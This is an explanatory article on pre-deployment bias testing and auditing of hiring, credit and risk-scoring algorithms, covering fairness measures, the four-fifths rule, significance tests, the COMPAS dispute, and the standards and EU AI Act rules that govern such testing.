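# Pre-deployment bias testing and third-party auditing of algorithms

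## What bias tests and algorithm audits are

A bias test measures how an algorithm's results differ between groups of people, for instance how many men and how many women a hiring program recommends for interview. An algorithm audit is broader. An auditor gathers evidence, usually including bias tests, and judges the algorithm against written requirements. Organisations use both on software that affects who gets a job, a loan or a diagnosis, or whom the police visit. Testing before deployment, when the software has not yet influenced any real decision, gives them a chance to find unjustified differences before anyone is harmed.

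Audits exist because the people who build an algorithm know much more about it than the people who depend on it. In its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, says that developers know more about a system than the organisations that buy it, and that buyers usually know more than the public or regulators. An auditor with specialist knowledge can narrow these gaps by examining the system and telling buyers, regulators and the public what it does.

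### One tool from design to use

This section uses a fictional example to explain most of the vocabulary. A software company builds a tool that scores résumés from 0 to 100. A hospital group is considering buying it to choose whom to interview for billing clerk jobs.

The company has to decide what the score should predict. Its records show how long clerks at earlier customers stayed, so it trains the tool to give high scores to résumés like those of people who stayed at least a year. The hospital group wants good clerks, but a long stay is only a proxy, or stand-in, for that. Inputs can be proxies too. The company deletes names and any mention of sex from the résumés, but a two-year gap in employment or a season in a women's hockey team still carries information about sex. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls such deletion naive for this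 reason.

Amazon stopped a résumé screener in 2015 after an internal review found that it was biased against women. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) recounts the case and cites a Reuters report that Amazon had made the program neutral to particular terms. This change did not guarantee that the program wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

The developer then tests its tool on 1,000 stored résumés, 600 from men and 400 from women, counting a score of 70 or more as a recommendation. The tool recommends 180 of the men and 84 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, so the rates are 30% for men and 21% for women. Men and women are both protected groups, meaning groups whose members share a characteristic, in this case sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives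 an impact ratio of 0.7, which is below the 0.8 warning line in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb.

That does not yet settle whether the tool is unfair. The answer depends largely on the base rate, the share of each group that truly has the property the algorithm predicts. If 40% of the men and 40% of the women would have stayed a year, a difference in how long they stay cannot explain the women's lower selection rate. If 40% of the men but only 28% of the women would have stayed, the scores may be reasonable predictions, and the question becomes whether the job requires staying a year. The company cannot look up the base rate, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed.

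The hospital group should not rely on the developer's figures alone, because its applicants differ from those in the company's files and it may choose a different cut-off. It therefore runs a buyer's test, in which the tool scores the group's own applicants for two months while recruiters continue to make decisions without seeing the scores. The group also has to examine how recruiters will use the scores. If they will read the 50 highest-scoring résumés and invite ten people, those ten invitations are the outcome that matters to an applicant. The regulators in the DRCF likewise want to know how an algorithm fits into the whole "decision architecture", including human review.

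Before signing, the group hires an audit firm. The software company grants the firm black-box access, which lets the auditors submit résumés and read the scores but not see the code or training data. This is enough for a paired test, in which they submit the same résumé twice, changing only the first name, and compare the scores. It is usually not enough to find the cause of a difference. The auditors would want white-box access for that, which extends to the model's internal workings and might show, for example, that employment gaps lower scores. Intermediate levels of access are common. According to Ferrara, an auditor in hiring or credit typically has the inputs, the protected attributes and the final ranking, but not the formula that produced it.

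The software company takes the audit report to a certification body, which certifies that version 3 of the tool meets a named standard for screening office staff. The company then prints the body's seal on its brochure.

Six months after the tool goes into use, the company retrains it on fresh data, so the old results may no longer hold. The DRCF notes that developers update some models weekly or even daily, that retraining can introduce new biases, and that a buyer can learn little about one use from a certificate for another. The hospital group therefore needs to monitor the tool by recalculating selection rates every month from its actual decisions. Monitoring covers real applicants and real recruiters, which testing before use can't fully reproduce, but by the time it reveals a fault, someone has already lost an interview. Testing before use can prevent that harm, but testers can't try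 every possible input or foresee how applicants will rewrite their résumés once they know a machine is reading them.

### Measurement, judgement and seal

A bias test produces a number, such as 0.7, which counts as a pass or a fail only once somebody has written down what is acceptable, for which groups and on what data. Auditors call these statements audit criteria, and they call the organisation being audited the auditee. For the résumé tool, one criterion might be that women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's among the buyer's own applicants over the past year, which a bias test can check. Another might be that the developer has recorded its reasons for predicting length of stay. Checking this requires somebody to read the documents and judge whether the reasons are good.

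Everyday usage is looser. For example, the yearly "bias audit" that New York City requires of hiring tools is mainly a calculation of rates.

In 2022 the DRCF found that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, algorithm auditing lacked specific rules and standards, and auditors could enter the market with no check on their quality. It wrote that an audit without agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". In 2025 Farley and Lansang still found no universally accepted standards.

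Auditors also collect different kinds of evidence. The DRCF calls it a governance audit when the auditor checks policies and paperwork, an empirical audit when the auditor measures inputs and outputs, and a technical audit when the auditor examines data, code and method. Each can miss problems that another would find. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an employer whose algorithm scores groups unequally and who then adjusts the scores until the groups come out even. An auditor who looks only at results will find nothing wrong, yet the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores on the basis of a protected characteristic. An auditor who looks only at procedures, meanwhile, can approve well-meant safeguards that do not work. The article concludes that auditors should examine process and outcome together. Its diagram of the audit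 process comes from Holistic AI, an audit company that would gain business from this advice, but the example is sound regardless.

In certification, a body with some authority reviews the test results or audit report and grants a seal or permission to sell. Some seals are voluntary, like the Fairtrade mark on coffee. In other fields, a product must pass a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets legal requirements, before it can be sold. The DRCF describes certification by private auditors as a weaker form of regulation than inspecting systems directly, but one that may be worth accepting because private auditors can cover far more systems than the regulator's own staff could. It prefers to use them as a supplement to direct inspection.

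### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, it pays a contractor to do the work, as in the hospital example. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the organisation. Writers do not agree on these labels. Farley and Lansang call hired firms "external" auditors and reserve "third-party" for outsiders, mostly researchers, who work without the auditee's knowledge or approval. The DRCF uses "third party" for commercial audit firms as well. Because usage varies, readers can't tell from the phrase "independent third-party audit" alone who paid for the audit.

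Internal auditors have the easiest access. They can question the company's engineers directly, and the company need not worry about its trade secrets. But they can also choose a standard the system already meets and keep bad results private. Amazon's internal review did stop a discriminatory tool, but Farley and Lansang found no sign that it followed an established standard.

Hired auditors have less access to a system than insiders but more than uninvited outsiders. They also need clients, and some potential clients would rather not know about problems. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the audit firm ORCAA, has said that the firm most often loses work because lawyers fear the audit will uncover a problem the company cannot fix, after which the company can no longer plead ignorance. Uninvited outsiders don't face that pressure, but with less access, they often have to guess at the data and the model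 behind the results they collect.

### What integrity covers besides bias

A hiring tool that picked applicants at random would select people from every group at about the same rate. It would pass a bias test but be useless for finding good clerks. The wider term "algorithmic integrity" is helpful because it also covers whether a tool works. An algorithm has integrity if it does what its maker claims, to a stated level, without unjustified differences between groups.

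An audit can check a tool's accuracy, meaning how often its predictions turn out right, and its reliability. A reliable tool should give the same résumé the same score on Monday and Tuesday, and in any file format. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a minority group. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's profits but refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect past discrimination in lending.

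An audit can also check whether a tool does what the company claims. A tool sold as finding the best clerks may instead predict who will stay a year, and it can be accurate, reliable and even-handed at that without doing what the company says. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, writes about this in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She considers this the central question about any screening device under US civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A false claim can do harm even when it doesn't disadvantage a protected group. In one of the recent algorithm audits listed by the DRCF, Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of Trivago, a hotel comparison site, and found that it favoured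 hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

### Where the practice came from

Auditing for discrimination is older than the software now being audited. Fair-housing campaigners in the United States sent pairs of people, one black and one white, to ask about the same flat with matching incomes and stories, then compared the answers they got. Researchers tested employers the same way, first with matched applicants and later with matched résumés that differed only in the name. Paired tests are good at catching disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats a person differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

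Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone gives a protected group substantially worse results, whatever the rule-maker intended. US law has covered it since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the employer.

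After *Griggs*, employers needed to know how to check their own selection procedures. Four federal agencies jointly issued rules for this in August 1978, in the notice *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. Under the guidelines, an employer compares selection rates between groups. A procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer can justify it, a rule that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Employers usually justify a procedure with a validation study, which is evidence that it picks out people who can do the job. A résumé-scoring tool is also a selection procedure, so much of today's bias testing descends from these rules for written exams and height requirements. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title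 VII*, declared the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they press employers to decide by race, and the EEOC planned to rescind its part of them.

In the 2010s researchers and journalists began using paired tests online. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues described methods including scraping, the automated collection of what a site displays, and the "sock puppet", a fake user whose traits and behaviour the researcher controls. The Wall Street Journal used 100 such accounts in 2021 to study what TikTok's algorithm recommended. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica instead used records to check a tool called COMPAS, which predicted whether people arrested in the United States would reoffend. It compared the predictions with what those people did over the following two years, and reported racial bias.

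Platforms did not always tolerate uninvited audits. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying whether its advertising system amplified political misinformation, saying that their data collection broke its terms of service. Farley and Lansang add that such work has carried legal risk under US computer-crime law for years, and that court rulings in 2020 and 2021 reduced the risk without removing it. Uninvited auditors also have to start late, because they can test only what the public can already access. To examine an algorithm before anyone uses it, an outsider needs the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to give access.

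## Fairness measures and pass marks

An auditor could report several figures about the résumé tool besides its impact ratio of 0.7. Suppose somebody knew whether each applicant would have stayed a year, including those the tool turned down. Of the 600 men, 240 (40%) would have stayed, and of the 400 women, 112 (28%) would have. The tool recommended 180 men, 135 of whom would have stayed, and 84 women, 63 of whom would have stayed.

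| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (recommended, out of all applicants) | 180/600 = 30% | 84/400 = 21% |
| False positive rate (recommended, out of those who would have left) | 45/360 = 12.5% | 21/288 = 7.3% |
| False negative rate (turned down, out of those who would have stayed) | 105/240 = 43.8% | 49/112 = 43.8% |
| Precision (would have stayed, out of those recommended) | 135/180 = 75% | 63/84 = 75% |

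Precision and false negative rates are alike for men and women, but selection rates and false positive rates differ. All four rows are correct, so someone has to decide which measures matter before judging whether the tool passes.

### What each measure counts

The simplest measures compare selection rates. If $s_g$ is a group's selection rate, $s_{\max}$ the highest rate of any group and $s_h$ the rate of a comparison group, then

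$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}},\qquad \text{demographic parity difference}=s_g-s_h .$$

For women applying through the résumé tool, these are 0.7 and minus 9 percentage points. Both protect a group's access to the job or loan, and an auditor can calculate them without knowing who would have turned out well. But because they leave that out, an employer who chose carefully among the men and at random among the women could still have equal rates. Ferrara's thesis adds that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

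The ratio and the difference can also lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 4% and 2% give a ratio of 0.5 but a gap of only two points. Rates of 90% and 75% give a ratio of 0.83, which looks acceptable, although the second group's members are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

Error rates take account of what people would actually have done. Here a "positive" is a prediction that someone has the property in question. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives,

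$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}.$$

Equal error rates protect people from being misjudged more often because of their group. Which kind of mistake does more harm depends on the use. In hiring, a false negative denies a good candidate an interview. In a bail hearing, where a positive means "high risk", a false positive can keep someone in jail. Error rates are misleading when the recorded outcomes are unreliable. In hiring, error rates usually can't be calculated because the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing.

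Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), needs outcomes only for the people selected:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

When precision is equal, a recommendation is equally reliable for men and women, so recruiters have no reason to trust recommendations of one group less. But precision doesn't measure how many good candidates the tool missed. A tool that recommended only the ten most obviously suitable women could have excellent precision for women while rejecting 102 of the 112 who would have stayed.

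Calibration applies to the whole range of scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines a score as well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the property, whatever their group:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{group }a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,\ \text{group }b)\quad\text{for every score }s,$$

where $Y=1$ means that the person has it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version, in which 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 must really have the property, in each group separately. Without calibration, they point out, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to group.

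A crude score can be calibrated. A lender could score every applicant by the average repayment rate in their postcode. If all racial groups within a postcode repaid at the same rate, this score would be perfectly calibrated by race, yet it would give low scores to creditworthy people in poor districts. Calibration also does not guarantee equal precision at a cut-off. Suppose a score of 60 means a 60% chance of staying and a score of 90 means a 90% chance, for both sexes. If half the recommended men and a tenth of the recommended women scored 90, and the rest scored 60, precision would be 75% for men and 63% for women.

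### The four-fifths rule and the size of the sample

The best-known pass mark is the four-fifths rule. eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) treat its 0.8 threshold as a general guide. A gap within that threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants atypical.

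To check statistical significance, auditors commonly use a two-sample z-test. It compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors call a result outside that range significant.

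If a tool selects 50% of one group and 38% of another, the impact ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. With 100 people in each group, $\hat p$ is 0.44, the denominator of z is about 0.070, and z is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.71, so the gap is not significant. With the same tool and the same rates but 150 people in each group, z is about 2.09 and the gap is significant. The gap becomes significant at 132 people per group.

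The two tests can give conflicting results when samples are very small or very large. If an employer selects five of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.4, but z is only about 1.4. If a large platform selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, but z is about 2.8. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the groups fare equally, because the auditor may have too little data to detect a difference.

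Whether a tool has to fail one test or both therefore matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. This definition is harder to meet than the guidelines' own, under which a low ratio is generally enough, though small numbers may excuse it. Where an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

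Applicants who don't state their sex or race add another kind of uncertainty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, bound it by assuming that every applicant with missing information belongs to the group under study, and that the tool selected either all of them or none. If an employer selects 40 of 100 women and half the men, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.8. If another 25 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 40/125 to 65/125, and the ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, but the range shows that a ratio just above 0.8 can mean little when many records are incomplete.

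National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC's planned rescission would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Disparate-impact liability would remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still rely on it. Employers would lose the guidelines' standard method for defending a challenged procedure. The 0.8 threshold could easily remain in use after the rescission, since auditors and software vendors routinely apply it.

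### Testing many groups and jobs

Comparing one result with the 1.96 line carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, so an auditor who checks 1,000 jobs with no real difference should expect about 50. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged results, on average.

For each comparison, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The auditor then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the k-th smallest is $0.05\times k/m$. The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and flags that comparison and every one before it. With five comparisons, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30, the auditor flags only the first two comparisons, even though four p-values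 are below 0.05.

When Bommasani and colleagues applied the correction to data from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, the share of jobs with adverse impact fell from 17.6% to 10.6% for black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. They note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose individual employers to investigate.

The procedure also lets an auditee game the test. Each extra comparison increases $m$, which lowers the limits, so a company could hide a real disparity by adding dozens of comparisons that nobody expects to show one. The auditor should therefore set the list of comparisons before seeing any results.

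### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, set off the best-known dispute about fairness measures. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that the tool had equal precision for both races, meaning that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct. Flores and colleagues, who were outside researchers, defended the tool as calibrated.

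Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both sides' figures sound. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. The imbalance was still large at 7, which some critics had proposed as a fairer cut-off than ProPublica's 4. A cut-off of 7 also misses many people who go on to reoffend, which is hard to justify given estimates that a miss costs 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

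The imbalance follows from arithmetic. In a group with base rate $p$, the true positives make up a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of everyone, and the false positives a share $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Precision fixes the ratio of false to true positives:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}.$$

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's relation:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR}).$$

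Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 will reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them and, to have a precision of 0.7, must also flag 150 of the 500 who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 300 will reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 13%. A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by letting precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. In Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so only a tool that predicted perfectly could have satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica.

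Chouldechova also calculated how the gap could affect penalties. If judges gave every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalty for people who wouldn't reoffend would differ between groups by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range between the two penalties. With false positive rates of 30% and 13% and penalties from nothing to 12 months, such people in the first group would serve about two months more on average. The same gap has quite different consequences where a high-risk label brings help instead of punishment.

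Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It concerns calibration within each group and two "balance" conditions: people who have the property should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so an employer or court can't avoid its limits by going back to unaided decisions.

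One way to choose a measure is by the harm each kind of error does. If the main danger is jailing people who would not have reoffended, false positive rates deserve priority. If a hospital is screening for a treatable cancer, missed cases are worse than false alarms. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. This approach is sensible, but people will still disagree about which measure to use, because defendants and potential victims will weigh the errors differently.

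Another reply is to allow tolerances. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. How much this matters depends on the gap between base rates. If both error rates are 30% in both groups, base rates of 42% and 40% produce precision of 63% and 61%, which most people would accept as equal. With Broward County's base rates, precision would be 71% and 60%.

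The base rates may also be inaccurate. Records of reoffending generally count arrests, and the police don't detect every crime. If they watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black reoffenders will appear in the data more often than white reoffenders who did the same things, and a score calibrated to arrests will overstate the difference in behaviour. This objection is strong for outcomes that depend on someone's discretion, as arrests do, and weaker for others. But an auditor still doesn't know the true rates, and the fairness measures will still conflict if any gap remains after correction.

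### Choosing the pass mark

After choosing a measure, an organisation has to decide how large a difference is too large. A fixed ratio such as 0.8 is easy to calculate, a regulator can announce it in advance, and an employer can't argue afterwards that its own case called for a different number. The ratio also measures the size of the disadvantage, which matters more to applicants than whether the difference is statistically significant.

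The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it ignores sample size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that such a threshold treats a group of 10 people the same as one of 10,000, producing false alarms in small groups and missing real disparities in large ones. They propose dropping the threshold and finding a violation whenever the gap is statistically significant. However, they express the four-fifths rule as a maximum difference of 0.2 in selection rates, when the rule actually requires a ratio of at least 0.8. An employer who selected 10% of men and 5% of women would pass their version, with a difference of 0.05, but fail the actual rule, with a ratio of 0.5.

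Significance testing solves the problem of small samples but creates one with large samples, where trivial gaps become statistically significant. The threshold is still arbitrary, since somebody has to choose the 5% level. Significance testing also favors companies with little data, because they will rarely fail. The federal guidelines partly address this last problem by allowing agencies to infer adverse impact from missing data when an employer has not kept the required records and a group is underrepresented in the job.

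A tolerance band can put the burden of proof on the company instead. The regulator might allow a gap of up to ten points and require the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably consistent with the data, to lie inside the band. If the selection rates are 50% and 48%, a test with 100 people in each group gives an interval of about −12 to 16 points, so the tool fails for lack of evidence. With 1,000 in each group, the interval is about −2 to 6 points and the tool passes. This rule suits testing before deployment, when the company can still collect more data, but it is hard on small vendors and small groups.

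The organisation can also compare the tool with the process it would replace. If recruiters working alone produce an impact ratio of 0.65 for women and the tool produces 0.75, rejecting the tool under the four-fifths rule leaves women worse off. Similarly, under the eCFR text, an employer choosing between two procedures that serve it about equally well should use the one with less adverse impact. But many employers have no usable records of how their recruiters performed, and a heavily biased tool could pass the comparison if the recruiters were even more biased. A comparison with people should therefore supplement an absolute limit.

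Developers have a reason to tune their tools to any published pass mark. A vendor that builds twenty versions of a tool and ships the one with the best ratio on the test data has partly selected for luck, so the ratio among real applicants will probably be worse. Gerchick and colleagues report a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that give the most flattering figures. They also point out that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", although the rule has shaped audit standards for hiring.

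A vendor can also raise the ratio by lowering the cut-off. The résumé tool has a ratio of 0.7 at a cut-off of 70. If the vendor lowered the cut-off until 70% of men and 60% of women passed, the ratio would rise to 0.86, but recruiters who interviewed from the top of the list would still pick much the same people. The guidelines say that cut-offs should normally match reasonable expectations of proficiency in the workforce, and that evidence that supports a pass/fail screen may not be enough to support ranking. An auditor can make tuning harder by fixing the cut-off in advance and testing on data the developer has never seen.

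### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can look fair by sex and by race and still disadvantage people at the intersection of the two. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply, and the tool selects 50, 30, 30 and 50 of them respectively. Men, women, black applicants and white applicants all have a selection rate of 40%, but black women and white men have an impact ratio of 0.6.

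Auditors can find such cases only by examining combined groups, which shrink quickly with each added characteristic. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how small a group can be before a test at the 5% level becomes useless. If the tool rejects half of all applicants, it has to reject at least nine members of a ten-person group before the auditor can call the group disadvantaged. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, as a selective employer's tool might, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because the test can't detect a disadvantage in a smaller group even if the tool rejects everyone in it.

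Their own method uses a test much like the z-test when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all selection rates as equally plausible, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and draws many pairs of rates that would fit the data. The auditor reports a violation if the middle 95% of the gaps between the paired rates excludes zero. The resulting intervals reflect the uncertainty in small groups better, but the method can't make up for the lack of data when there are only a dozen applicants.

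Kearns and colleagues had earlier suggested multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. A 40-point gap affecting 1% of applicants then counts as 0.4 points, while a two-point gap affecting half of them counts as one point. Ferrara and colleagues cite the criticism that this weighting leaves small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. It is better to report the small group's figures with their uncertainty, call the result inconclusive, and keep collecting data.

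### Scores and rankings

Many tools produce a score or a ranked list and leave the decision to the employer, so there is no single selection rate to compare. Under New York City's rules, the auditor instead finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group scoring above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

The method is practical because a vendor may serve hundreds of employers with different cut-offs, and the median gives them all a common reference point. But few employers interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the reported ratio is 0.92. If the 20 highest scorers are 14 men and six women, an employer who interviews only those 20 has a ratio of 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues call the choice of the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across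 the whole distribution of scores, with attention to the thresholds that employers use. At a minimum, a buyer should ask for the ratio at its own cut-off.

None of these ratios shows whether a gap in a ranking reflects differences in relevant qualifications. Ferrara's thesis describes a test for this called CONDOR, which needs no access to the model. It removes from both the ranking and the protected characteristic whatever the features explain, then checks whether the remainders are still associated. If they are, people with the same qualifications are placed differently depending on their group. The auditor still has to decide which features are legitimate. If years of unbroken employment count as a qualification, the test will treat a penalty for a career break as explained, even if most of the people with career breaks are women.

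## What standards and laws require to be tested

Most technical standards on bias list steps that an organisation should follow and document, such as identifying the groups at risk and recording why it chose a particular fairness measure. They leave the organisation to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Standards for physical products, by contrast, often set numerical limits. A toy standard can cap the amount of lead in paint, so a laboratory can measure the paint and fail a toy that exceeds the cap.

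Two developers could therefore follow the same standard, build the same résumé tool and disagree on whether it passes. If the first chose to test the impact ratio and set a minimum of 0.8, the tool would fail with its ratio of 0.7. If the second chose to test precision and allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between the sexes, the tool would pass, because its recommendations are right 75% of the time for both.

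### The published standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. Their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) is a technical report, a type of document that informs readers but contains no requirements. A vendor that advertises "compliance with TR 24027" is therefore claiming very little. The report describes measures such as demographic parity and the comparison of error rates. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) counts 23 types of bias among the report's definitions.

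ISO/IEC TS 12791 is more practical. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it as *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), provisionally for an initial three years. It covers software that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. An organisation first identifies the people affected and writes acceptance criteria, which are the results the system must reach. It then tests the data and the running model, and keeps checking after release. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, observe that the specification avoids directly addressing what bias is and how to mitigate it properly, a politically sensitive matter on which an international body would struggle to agree.

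ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. A certification body can refuse to certify a company with poor policies or records, but it does not test the company's products. A hospital group can therefore learn from a vendor's certificate that the vendor has a system for managing AI risks, but not how the vendor's résumé tool treats women.

In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which offers useful but non-binding guidance. It separates statistical bias from human bias, such as a recruiter's tendency to trust a score too much, and from systemic bias, which comes from how institutions work. Its main point is that developers who correct only statistical bias will miss the other two.

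IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, calls for organisations to keep a "bias profile", a record of whom a system might affect, which biases the developers considered and how they dealt with them. The European draft standard prEN 18283 uses the same term.

| Document | What the organisation measures | Who sets the limit | Can a system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Nothing required; the report describes possible measures | The organisation, if anyone | No |
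| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Data and model behaviour, against acceptance criteria | The organisation | Only against its own criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How well its management system works | The organisation | No, though the organisation can fail certification |
| NIST SP 1270 | Nothing required | The organisation, if anyone | No |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Bias affecting the groups it has identified | The organisation | Only against its own criteria |
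| prEN 18283 (draft) | Data and outputs, with a chosen measure for each risk | The provider | Yes, against tolerances it fixed before testing |

Standards bodies have good reasons not to set a single numerical limit for all uses. Fairness measures conflict, and the right choice for a cancer screen is probably wrong for a hiring tool. But standards bodies could set separate limits for separate uses, as the four-fifths rule does for employment, and so far they have not.

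### The route through the EU AI Act

These documents are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, gives some standards legal weight. Deman (2026) identifies five of its articles as most central to bias: Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. None of the five sets a maximum difference between groups.

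The company that makes the résumé tool (the "provider" under the Act) would first work out whether the tool is "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including many in employment, credit, education and welfare. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that a listed system poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, which should include a tool that scores their résumés.

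The provider then has to meet Article 10. It must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under the passage reproduced by Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the data sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If the company trained its tool on the records of 3,000 male clerks and 40 female ones, it would struggle to defend the data as representative of the hospital group's applicants. The article does not define how many women would be sufficient. (A new Article 4a governs when a provider may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.)

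A provider can show that it has met such requirements by following a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, it is then up to public authorities to prove that the product does not conform. A provider may demonstrate compliance in some other way, but it does not get this presumption.

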